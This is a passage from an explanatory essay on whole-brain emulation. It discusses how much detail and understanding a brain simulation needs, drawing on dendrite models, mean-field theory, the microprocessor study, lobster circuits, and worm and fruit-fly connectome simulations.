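Researchers have measured how much this matters by finding what size of artificial neural network can imitate one cell. Such a network has layers of simple units that each sum weighted inputs from the layer before, and training adjusts the weights. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output takes at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the threshold at the cell body. The review also describes experiments in which calcium channels allow a dendrite to solve "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't do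 that.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to imitate a whole cell at millisecond precision. The cell was a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. The networks learned to predict when it would fire in response to random spikes at its synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (one between input and output) was enough to match an integrate-and-fire neuron, but matching the pyramidal neuron took seven layers of 128 units. The final version of the paper, published in 2021 under the same title, gives a range of five to eight layers.

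Most of the depth came from NMDA receptors, channels that pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. An input's effect therefore depends on which neighbouring synapses have been active in the last few tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer of 128 units matched it equally well. A single hidden unit still failed, so other features of the cell must also contribute.

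The networks imitated a simulated neuron receiving random input, and nobody knows how much of this complexity a living brain uses. Beniaguev and colleagues also called their measure an upper bound, because their training may have missed a smaller network that would do as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that these networks came close to their best performance with only four layers.

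The seven-layer network had nearly 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with a model that had about 8,000. Their model groups inputs by branch, combines them nonlinearly and stores the result in internal memories that slowly fade. It needed 10 to 20 of these memories to predict accurately, compared with the two variables in Izhikevich's model.

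If a program uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, 10¹¹ copies of the seven-layer network need roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, while the same number of copies of the smaller model need roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The computing fell more than a thousandfold because of a better idea of what kind of unit a neuron is, as the trade-off would suggest. Both figures extrapolate from one type of cell, and other types would need their own fits.

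*Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that the number of functional compartments in a neuron depends on which aspect of dendritic function one considers, so these models don't settle whether a neuron needs five compartments or 10,000. Enough compartments to predict spikes may be too few to predict how synapses change during learning.

Recordings from real brains seem to support the use of simple units. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, modelled each recorded neuron as a unit that adds up the separate contributions of other neurons and ignores any effects of their combinations. Across several species and brain regions, such units explained most of the variability in activity. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, gives the figures as more than 90 per cent in mouse recordings and 62 per cent in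 the worm *C. elegans*.

Dehghani objects that a coarse measurement can make a complicated mechanism look additive. In a toy example, a neuron has six on-off inputs, three on each of two branches. It fires with a probability of 6 per cent, plus 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all active. A model that adds up the separate effects of all six inputs captures 55 per cent of the available information about when the neuron fires. With one summary value per branch, an additive model captures 81 per cent of the information that remains, and with a single value for the whole cell it captures 99 per cent. The additive model fits better because the coarser measurements discard the combinations of inputs, even though the neuron itself is just as complicated.

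Lynn's percentages avoid part of this problem because they measure the share of a neuron's *total* variability, including whatever the measurement has lost. But the model predicts each neuron's activity from the simultaneous activity of other recorded neurons, which may not be connected to it, so the model's success doesn't show that the cell itself computes a sum. Successful prediction may still be enough for a coarse simulation, provided that the simulation stays in conditions like those of the recordings.

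Even if real neurons use everything their dendrites can do, intelligence might not depend on it. *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain-research centre (ELSC), puts one cortical neuron as equivalent to 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. If a few hundred simple units can do the job of one complex neuron, dendrites affect how much hardware intelligence needs rather than whether simple units can produce it. A system that doesn't copy the brain may also not need the particular functions that dendrites compute.

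Simple units may not be the most efficient choice, even when they work. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) compared networks that divided a fixed number of parameters differently between more neurons and more complex ones. The networks had to add spoken digits or predict the next character of a text. On both tasks, neurons of intermediate complexity gave the best results. In the text task, quadrupling the number of parameters changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Complicated neurons may therefore have had an evolutionary advantage, but the networks made of simpler ones also worked.

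### From many neurons to one rate

Population models go further and drop individual neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews one family of these, called mean-field models, and explains how to derive them from individual neurons. They are so named because they assume each neuron responds to the average activity around it rather than to particular neighbours.

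The derivation starts by replacing a neuron's equations with a transfer function, *F*, which gives its steady firing rate for any rates of excitatory and inhibitory input. When thousands of weak, nearly independent inputs arrive, the voltage fluctuates around an average. The modeller can then estimate how often the voltage crosses the firing threshold from just three statistics: the average voltage and the size and speed of the fluctuations. With a fixed threshold, the estimate scored about 85 per cent for its fit to simulated neurons. Letting the threshold vary with these three statistics, using four fitted constants, raised the score to 99 per cent. The constants compensate for the behaviour of the sodium channels and much else that the formula leaves out.

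Next, the modeller divides time into bins of length *T*, often between 5 and 20 milliseconds. Each of the *N* neurons in the group fires at most once per bin, with probability *TF*. Given the activity in the previous bin, the neurons fire independently, so the total number of spikes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin.

Finally, the modeller stops tracking the whole distribution and keeps only the average rate and its variance. If the group is large and its activity stable, even the variance can go, which leaves one equation for the average rate *ν*:

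*T* d*ν*/d*t* = *F*(*ν*) − *ν*

The group's rate moves towards the rate at which a typical neuron would fire, given the present activity of the network.

This assumes that the neurons in a group are alike and that their inputs change slowly enough for each neuron to settle into a steady response. It also assumes that the group's current activity contains everything relevant about its past. The equation discards the exact timing of spikes, the wiring inside the group, the dendrites, and any record of which neurons fired.

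### When is an average enough?

Bostrom hoped to simulate groups of 1,000 neurons as single units. If each neuron in such a group fires 5 times a second, it has a probability *p* = 0.05 of firing in any 10 milliseconds, so the group produces 50 spikes on average in that time. If the neurons fire independently, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*) = 47.5 and the standard deviation is about 7 spikes. The average then describes the group well, because the actual count is usually within 14 per cent of it.

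Now suppose that each pair of neurons has a correlation, *ρ*, of 0.01. That is so weak that someone who recorded two of the cells would have trouble noticing it. The variance becomes:

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The term in square brackets is about 11, because each neuron tends slightly to fire together with the 999 others. The standard deviation rises to about 23 spikes, or 46 per cent of the average.

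Using a larger group barely helps. With 100,000 independent neurons, the standard deviation of the total would be 1.4 per cent of the average, but with the same weak correlation it is still 44 per cent. However many correlated neurons there are, their total varies at least as much, relative to its average, as the total of about 100 independent ones.

The size of the fluctuations matters when the receiving cells respond nonlinearly. If another group reacts only to 70 spikes or more, independent neurons will reach that number in about one window in several hundred, and correlated neurons in nearly one in five, assuming the correlated counts follow a bell curve. Both average 50 spikes, so a model that tracks only the average would predict the same response to both.

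Correlated firing among neurons doesn't make a coarse model less accurate if the correlation comes from something the model already tracks. For example, neurons will fire together if the whole group's input rises and falls, and a rate equation that includes this input will follow the changes. Errors come from correlations that remain after the model has accounted for the group's current state.

Even a perfectly steady total may omit information that affects the receiving cells. In the independent case, a list of which of the 1,000 neurons fired contains about 286 bits of information, while the total number of spikes contains about 5. The other 281 bits make no difference to receiving cells that give every neuron the same weight, but if the cells have learned to respond to particular combinations, a model that keeps only the total can't reproduce those responses. A modeller could divide the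 neurons into smaller groups whose members have similar connections, but finding those groups requires knowledge of the circuit.

### What population models reproduce

Bossard and colleagues describe tests of a population model against a simulated network of 10,000 spiking neurons. The model reproduced the spread of spontaneous activity and the average voltage, but its firing rates were slightly too high and its voltage fluctuations too small. The modellers attributed the small fluctuations to residual synchrony in the network, which their equations exclude. The model also did not reproduce a resonance at about 50 cycles a second or the long quiet period that follows a strong stimulus. Adding one variable for the neurons' gradual fatigue (adaptation) allowed it to reproduce the quiet period and to alternate between active and silent phases.

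Whole-brain versions link many such groups according to maps of the brain's large nerve tracts. A 2025 model covers 68 regions of the cortex, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. In brain scans, the regions' activity follows their anatomical connections more closely in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol, but not under ketamine. The model reproduced this pattern but overestimated the increase.

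These models need very little computing power. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, note that an ordinary desktop computer can solve models in which each equation covers hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. But these models are far coarser than the population level in the roadmap. The 2025 model has 136 groups, while the roadmap's population level has 10⁸. All the regions in the 2025 model share the same internal settings and differ only in their connections. The model can show how the cortex as a whole changes between waking and sleep, but it cannot store what a person knows.

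The approximations hold best when neurons fire irregularly and are only weakly synchronised. They can fail when many neurons synchronise, when inputs change faster than the neurons can settle, or when the network is close to switching from one state to another. They also do badly when a group mixes very different kinds of neuron. Bossard and colleagues rederived the original equation for the variance and found an error. Their correction doubles the predicted variance for a group with no feedback and quadruples it for one with moderate inhibitory feedback (a gain of −0.5). The error doesn't affect models that track only averages. It isn't yet known whether the corrected equation agrees better with simulated spiking networks.

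A modeller can also fit a coarse unit directly instead of deriving it. Bossard and colleagues describe a neural network that learned how the average rate and voltage of a simulated spiking network change over time. It even reproduced a chaotic regime missing from its training data. A fitted unit like this still needs a good detailed model to learn from, and it may fail in conditions that its training didn't cover.

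### Chaos and noise

Even with perfect equations, nobody could predict a particular brain's spikes for long, because chaos makes small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubled every 20 milliseconds, for example, an initial error of one part in a trillion would grow to full size in 40 doublings, or 0.8 seconds. Measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 0.2 seconds.

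Even the brain wouldn't repeat its own spikes, since its synapses are unreliable and the cortex responds noticeably differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next. Bossard and colleagues therefore argue that for many questions, matching each spike is neither possible nor the right test. A model can get every spike wrong and still have the right average rate and variability. Scale separation can also hold when the small parts behave chaotically, as in a gas, whose pressure obeys a simple law even though its molecules move chaotically.

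Sandberg and Bostrom cite a finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. A simulation that differs from the original by one spike might therefore make a different choice, which would matter to someone trying to predict the animal's next move. But if the original could have made either choice, the simulation may be just as good at the task, and it can even count as a faithful copy under the less strict standard they propose.

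An error that is small compared with the brain's own noise can still matter if it always goes in the same direction. Suppose a neuron receives input from 1,000 synapses of equal strength, each varying randomly by 20 per cent. Most of the variation cancels out, so the total varies by only about 0.6 per cent. If a simulation makes every synapse 1 per cent too weak, the error is tiny compared with the noise at any one synapse, but the total is also 1 per cent too low, which is more than its natural variation. Living neurons can adjust their own excitability to counter such drifts, but a simulated neuron can do so only if the modeller has included the mechanism.

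## How much understanding does each level need?

A modeller who wants to build that self-correction into a simulated neuron has to know how living neurons adjust their excitability, but not what the neuron contributes to thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish these two kinds of knowledge. Component understanding means knowing how each part responds to its inputs and changes over time. Functional understanding means knowing what a circuit computes and why its organisation achieves that.

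They think that understanding the brain's parts and having a database of them is in principle enough to run an emulator, even if nobody can explain its behaviour. In their view, researchers could learn everything about the parts and how they interact without discovering how these produce intelligence.

They also draw a diagram that plots understanding of function against understanding of detail. In theory, an emulation could be built with a complete understanding of detail and almost no understanding of function. In practice, they expect it to require somewhat more, though still far less than a full understanding of how the brain thinks. One reason is that a brain contains far more than anyone can measure, so a team needs some theory of which properties matter before it can decide what to leave out. The team also has to be able to tell whether the emulation works. For example, if a simulated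 cortex settles into slow waves, someone has to know what sleep looks like to tell whether the model is sleeping or malfunctioning.

### Do finer models need less understanding?

The table shows what a modeller has to put in at each level, and what the simulation then produces without a theory.

| Smallest part | What the modeller must know | What the simulation then produces |
|---|---|---|
| Group of neurons | What each group does with its input, and how learning changes that | Interactions between groups |
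| Neuron | When each type of neuron fires, and how its synapses change | Rhythms and group activity |
| Compartment | Which ion channels each branch has, and how synapses change | Firing patterns of whole neurons |
| Metabolites and proteins | Which molecules react, how fast, and what switches genes on | Changes in synapses |
| Single molecule | The forces between atoms, and where every molecule is | Reaction rates and everything above |

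The premise that coarser levels need more understanding looks right at the two extremes, molecules and brain regions. Between them, each step to a finer level removes one unknown but adds several others.

Simulating learning, for example, requires different knowledge at different levels. In 1998 Bostrom noted that nobody completely understood the brain's learning mechanisms. The best-known candidate was Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. He thought the brain would need at least one further rule, driven by reward, but perhaps only two or three rules altogether. The makers of a spiking model have to supply those rules. In a model of proteins, the changes in synapses would follow from the chemistry, but its makers would have to know which proteins react with which, at what rates and in which cells, and how a neuron's activity switches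 its genes on and off.

Researchers can answer many of those smaller questions separately in the laboratory, without knowing what the brain does with the result. But there are many of them, and some wrong answers could spoil the whole simulation. The list of unknown rules gets shorter again only at the level of single molecules, where the reaction rates follow from physics, but no computer will ever run a model at that level. So functional understanding probably matters less at finer levels, while the need for component understanding probably peaks somewhere in the middle. That peak is uncomfortably close to the levels that most participants in the Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom list as a separate assumption that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately.

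### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against this assumption in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an MIT Technology Review article. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected AI far beyond human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways to get the software for human-level AI: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

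Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows instead of accelerating. They added, in a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that the brain's neurons look more varied the more closely anyone examines them. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes them as saying that a computer's transistors are identical, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain to do something in particular.

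Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding how its parts behave, because even a good scan leaves that out. It gave the example of a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

This is a strong objection, but it concerns component understanding. Someone who also knew the stiffness of the feathers and the pull of the muscles could simulate the air around a beating wing, and the simulated bird would stay up even if nobody had a theory of lift. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, similarly replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that simulation does not require functional understanding, but a scan records structure, and somebody still has to find the rules for how that structure behaves.

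In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and hadn't answered its arguments. Two of those arguments are relevant to the brake, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces both. One is that the processing in a brain region is often simpler than the neurons that make it up. Kurzweil also said that researchers already had effective models of several dozen regions. If he is right, a theory of a region might be simpler than a theory of its cells, and coarser levels could be easier to understand, the opposite of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. But a region's simple description could be very hard to find, and the case for simplicity is strongest for tissue like the retina, whose function people already knew.

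Kurzweil's other argument is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he put at 30 to 100 million bytes once redundancy is removed. In a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers, described in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he gave the figure as about 50 million bytes, compressed from 800 million. The roadmap's spiking model of a brain takes up about 160 million times as much memory as those 50 million bytes. Evolution therefore can't have specified each synapse separately, which counts against Allen and Greaves if their "every structure" includes synapses. The rest of the information has to come from growth and experience, and simulating growth would require the chemistry that nobody has worked out. Myers and Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone. A short description can also be hard to understand, in the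 way that someone can read the one page of rules for Go and still not be a strong player.

AI Impacts judged that Allen's qualitative claims could not settle whether progress would be too slow, since people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Even if the brake is real, it slows a modeller only when the newly discovered details matter. With good scale separation, a modeller could ignore most of the variation among neurons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* counters Allen's kind of argument differently, by pointing out that heavier-than-air flight arrived about when one would have predicted from the power of engines relative to bird muscle, even though much about birds was still mysterious. This supports the case for building AI without copying the brain, but not for simulating the brain, which is more like copying a bird.

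### A processor that anyone can simulate

Identical parts don't make a system easy to understand either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. A close variant of it ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon, mapped the connections of its 3,510 main transistors and used the map to build a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these games as the chip's behaviours.

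They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of 186 others stopped only one game. The transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and the games happen to use these circuits differently, so it would be careless to conclude that the chip has transistors dedicated to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

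The other methods produced similar results:

- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. None of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct role in setting the brightness.
- Averaging the activity over small areas gave rhythms that looked like recordings from brains. They were a by-product of the computation.
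- A statistical test of which areas influence each other correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but not how it processes information.

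Jonas and Kording had complete data and a perfect simulation, but still learned much less about the chip than an engineering student does. This supports the claim that understanding the components is enough to make a system run. The simulation needed the wiring and the transistor's response to its inputs, and it would work equally well for someone who didn't know what a register was. Their result also suggests that a complete emulation of a brain wouldn't automatically explain the brain.

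The chip also shows how much computing power understanding can save. The simulation ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the original chip ran at more than a million. Programmers who understand the chip have written emulators that match the original's speed on an ordinary computer.

Even here, knowledge of function helped to complete the map. The photographs didn't show a further 1,018 transistors of a different kind, but the team that mapped the chip inferred them from the layout of the surrounding circuits because they knew how engineers build such circuits. A team filling gaps in a brain scan would have no designer's conventions to go by.

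Jonas and Kording raise several objections to the comparison themselves. A brain is analogue, slower and far more parallel than a processor, its neurons have many more inputs than transistors do, and it evolved rather than being designed by a team. They also used only the first seconds of three games, with nobody playing, and had no task that isolated a single operation such as addition. With such a task, they might have learned much more from disabling transistors. Several of their methods were classic ones taught in graduate courses, and newer tools might do better.

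The processor also differs from a brain in a way that makes it a harder case in one respect. It is a general-purpose machine running a program stored elsewhere, so it could hardly have parts devoted to one game. Brains do have parts with particular jobs, and damage to the visual cortex, for example, causes blindness. Still, Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had pointed out how little such findings explain. In his story, a neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and correctly concludes that video needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

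In other ways the chip is much easier to study than a brain. It has one main kind of part, it behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can change anything in it. The standard methods still failed to explain it, which is a reason to be wary of them. This doesn't show that brains are impossible to understand. Jonas and Kording think the processor can be understood, and they attribute the failure to the approach. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for the adders.

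### Twenty million lobster circuits

A transistor behaves the same way in every copy of a chip, but neurons and synapses vary from one animal to another, and a modeller has to find numbers for all of them. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how exact those numbers need to be. They modelled the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in the lobster's nervous system that produces a rhythm for moving the stomach. Three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. The circuit was already among the best understood in any animal, and Sandberg and Bostrom name the ganglion that contains it as one of the few systems whose models are not far simpler than the original.

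The simplified circuit has three model neurons and seven synapses. Prinz and colleagues chose five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third. Each of the three synapses onto that third neuron could have six strengths, and each of the other four could have five, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits, which took several months on a computer cluster.

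About 20 per cent of the simulated circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 were within the natural range. These circuits included every combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Two circuits could have nearly the same rhythm even though the properties they compared differed at least threefold.

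The model leaves out two types of cell and gives each neuron a single compartment, so real circuits may be more constrained. Experiments nevertheless support the model's result. Marder told the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018) that many important properties differ two- to sixfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, connected living neurons to a simulated one and found that adjusting the circuit could compensate for differences between the living cells. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (May 2026) found that a set of simpler pyloric models with the same rhythm spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range on 7 of 15 parameters.

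A detailed model therefore doesn't need any single property to be exactly right, as long as the others suit it. But almost 98 per cent of the settings failed, and averaging measurements from many animals may produce a setting that fails. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two strengths is 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, another has 6 and 2, and both are healthy. The averages are 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so a circuit with those strengths wouldn't work.

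Trying every setting soon becomes impossible too. A later model of the same circuit has 31 parameters, and trying five values for each would mean about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) uses a trained neural network to find the whole range of settings that fit the recordings, not just one. The method can't identify which of these settings the animal has unless the data distinguish them.

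That matters when conditions change. Crab circuits that look alike at normal temperatures break down in different ways when it gets very hot or cold, according to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020). A modeller who has matched only the ordinary rhythm may therefore have the wrong circuit without knowing it. Any setting that keeps working is enough for human-level capability, but copying a particular brain requires that brain's own setting. Living neurons also seem to tune themselves towards a setting that works, so a modeller who knew the tuning rules might be able to start from rough values and let the simulation adjust them. This would require far fewer measurements but a little more understanding of the components.

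The lobster results are also encouraging for coarse models. If hundreds of thousands of different circuits produce the same rhythm, a unit that generates the rhythm can stand in for any of them, and its maker can ignore most of what varies from animal to animal. But the maker has to know that the rhythm is the feature that matters. That is fairly obvious in the lobster's stomach, because the circuit drives muscles. Nobody can say with the same confidence which features of activity in a patch of human cortex the rest of the brain uses. The unit would also need to respond correctly to heat, hormones and other conditions the brain normally encounters, and circuits with the same rhythm do not all respond to these in the same way.

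### Which comes first?

As Bostrom pointed out, efficient 1,000-neuron modules may not be ready in time for the first human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expect early emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because the first teams won't have the experience or the test systems to tell which details they can drop. Two participants at the Oxford workshop thought the first emulation might need to model protein complexes, while mature ones could mostly model spiking neurons or compartments. By the roadmap's figures, the first emulation would then need between a hundred thousand and a trillion times as much computing power as later ones.

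A running emulation would make simplification much easier, even if nobody understood how it worked. Its owners could remove one kind of detail, run it again and see whether it still behaved normally. They could also train a unit to imitate a group of neurons with less computation, as researchers have done for single cells. Neither procedure requires anyone to know what the neurons compute. Jonas and Kording's difficulties don't rule this out, since testing whether a part matters is much easier than explaining it. The tests would be slow, especially any that check whether a simplified synapse still supports learning.

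A whole brain may not be necessary for this work. Moravec had his shortcut for the retina without one, and a detailed model of a small piece of cortex could provide training data for a coarse replacement. But an isolated piece may receive unrealistic input and never show some of the behaviour that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to alternate, using limited emulations to find out what to measure next and better measurements to improve the emulations. Research on the pyloric circuit has developed in roughly this way. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (2025), modellers returned to the 2004 circuit, built 100 versions with similar rhythms and changed their properties. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which is a problem for anyone hoping to model a brain from its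 wiring.

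## How far do wiring diagrams and recordings take a model?

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not their ion channels. A modeler has to measure the missing values, borrow them from studies of other cells, or adjust them until the model matches the animal. These methods depend on data, which is distinct from both computing power and understanding. Enough data might replace a good deal of theory.

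Worms and flies are good animals for testing how far wiring diagrams and recordings take a model, because hardware isn't an obstacle. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. If modellers had lacked only computing power, somebody would probably have emulated the worm decades ago.

### Why is there still no emulated worm?

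The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but it had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled it by assuming that a few mapped neurons were typical of the others. The map also couldn't show how strong each connection was or, in many cases, whether it excited or inhibited the receiving cell.

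Recordings from living worms could supply those numbers, but they are hard to make. According to Schons, the best ones capture about half the neurons when the worm can't move and less than a third when it crawls. A crawling worm swings its head, which is 50 micrometres wide, by nearly twice that width every second, and it twists into shapes that no current tracking software can follow.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with measured wiring and a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. Reproducing crawling is limited evidence that a model's settings match the real worm's, because crawling is a repeating wave of bends that many different settings could probably produce, as with the lobster's rhythm.

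The steps between input and movement are harder to get right. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Left alone, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement. The researchers also stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the responses with measurements from real worms, taken in an experiment that had tested the wiring diagram itself.

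### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms genetically modified to make each neuron respond to purple light and to produce a calcium sensor, a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, they activated a single neuron with a focused laser and watched what the others did. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and got results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

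In 1,310 pairs, or about 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many others seemed to respond sometimes, so 6 per cent is a minimum. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, but a large fraction of them passed a separate test for having *no* effect on each other.

A signal can also reach a neuron through intermediate cells, so Randi and colleagues built a model that follows every route. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, used gene activity to infer which connections were inhibitory, and made common assumptions about timing. The pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

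The connection strengths might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues had a computer choose the strength and sign of every connection to match the recordings as closely as possible, without adding connections to the map. The match improved but was still poor. Unless the model's other simplifications caused the remaining mismatch, no set of strengths could have produced a good match.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but when Randi and colleagues activated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, which the wiring diagram would not predict. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, those responses shrank or disappeared. Overall, the mutants'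 neural responses also matched the wiring diagram better than those of normal worms, though still not well.

It is less clear how much of the mismatch this explains. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only in this way, few compared with 1,310, although they expect the true number to be higher. Even before they were immobilised, the engineered worms moved at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so their signals may not be typical. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in a large brain, because they have much further to drift. Modellers still often leave them out, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* acknowledges that its own worm model does so.

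The measurements were useful even without an explanation. For each response, Randi and colleagues calculated a kernel, a curve that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's. A simulation using only these kernels was better than either the synapse counts or the model built from them at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* takes a similar approach. Its model learned from recordings to predict each neuron's activity from the past activity of the neurons connected to it, and the researchers could then stimulate the simulated neurons.

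Here, data took the place of understanding the components, since nobody had to know which molecule carried a signal or how many cells it passed through. But a kernel describes only the conditions in which someone measured it. Randi and colleagues activated one neuron at a time, so their atlas can't show cases where a neuron responds only when two others fire together.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

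Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had much more success with wiring in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain as point neurons, using a connectome with about 50 million synapses.

The model's neurons differ only in their connections. Each rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and drifts back towards rest without input. A spike changes the voltage of every cell that receives it, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the spiking neuron is predicted to release. Shiu and colleagues took almost every other number from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Because a synapse's effect builds up slowly and leaks away, the model's equations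 imply that roughly 160 excitatory synapses must be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

When they then made the sugar-sensing neurons fire, the activity always reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

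Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test in real flies, 91 per cent were right. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of the predictions came from a single experiment in which "no" was usually the correct answer. In that experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron with light and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was right about 91. It was therefore right about 101 types in total, but someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 92. Of the 58 predictions from outside this experiment, about 49 (84 per cent) were right.

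That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, especially since some of its answers were new. The model predicted that a little-known class of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis, but wouldn't stop it from doing so for very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food with a little salt in it. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this.

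The model's failures are informative too. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, no neuron fires until something stimulates it, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. Another neuron, Usnea, has a strong effect in real flies but not in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the neuron were silent.

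Shiu and colleagues also relied on existing knowledge of what the cells at both ends of the circuit do, and the connectome supplied everything in between. Biologists already knew which cells taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and the team chose feeding and grooming partly for that reason.

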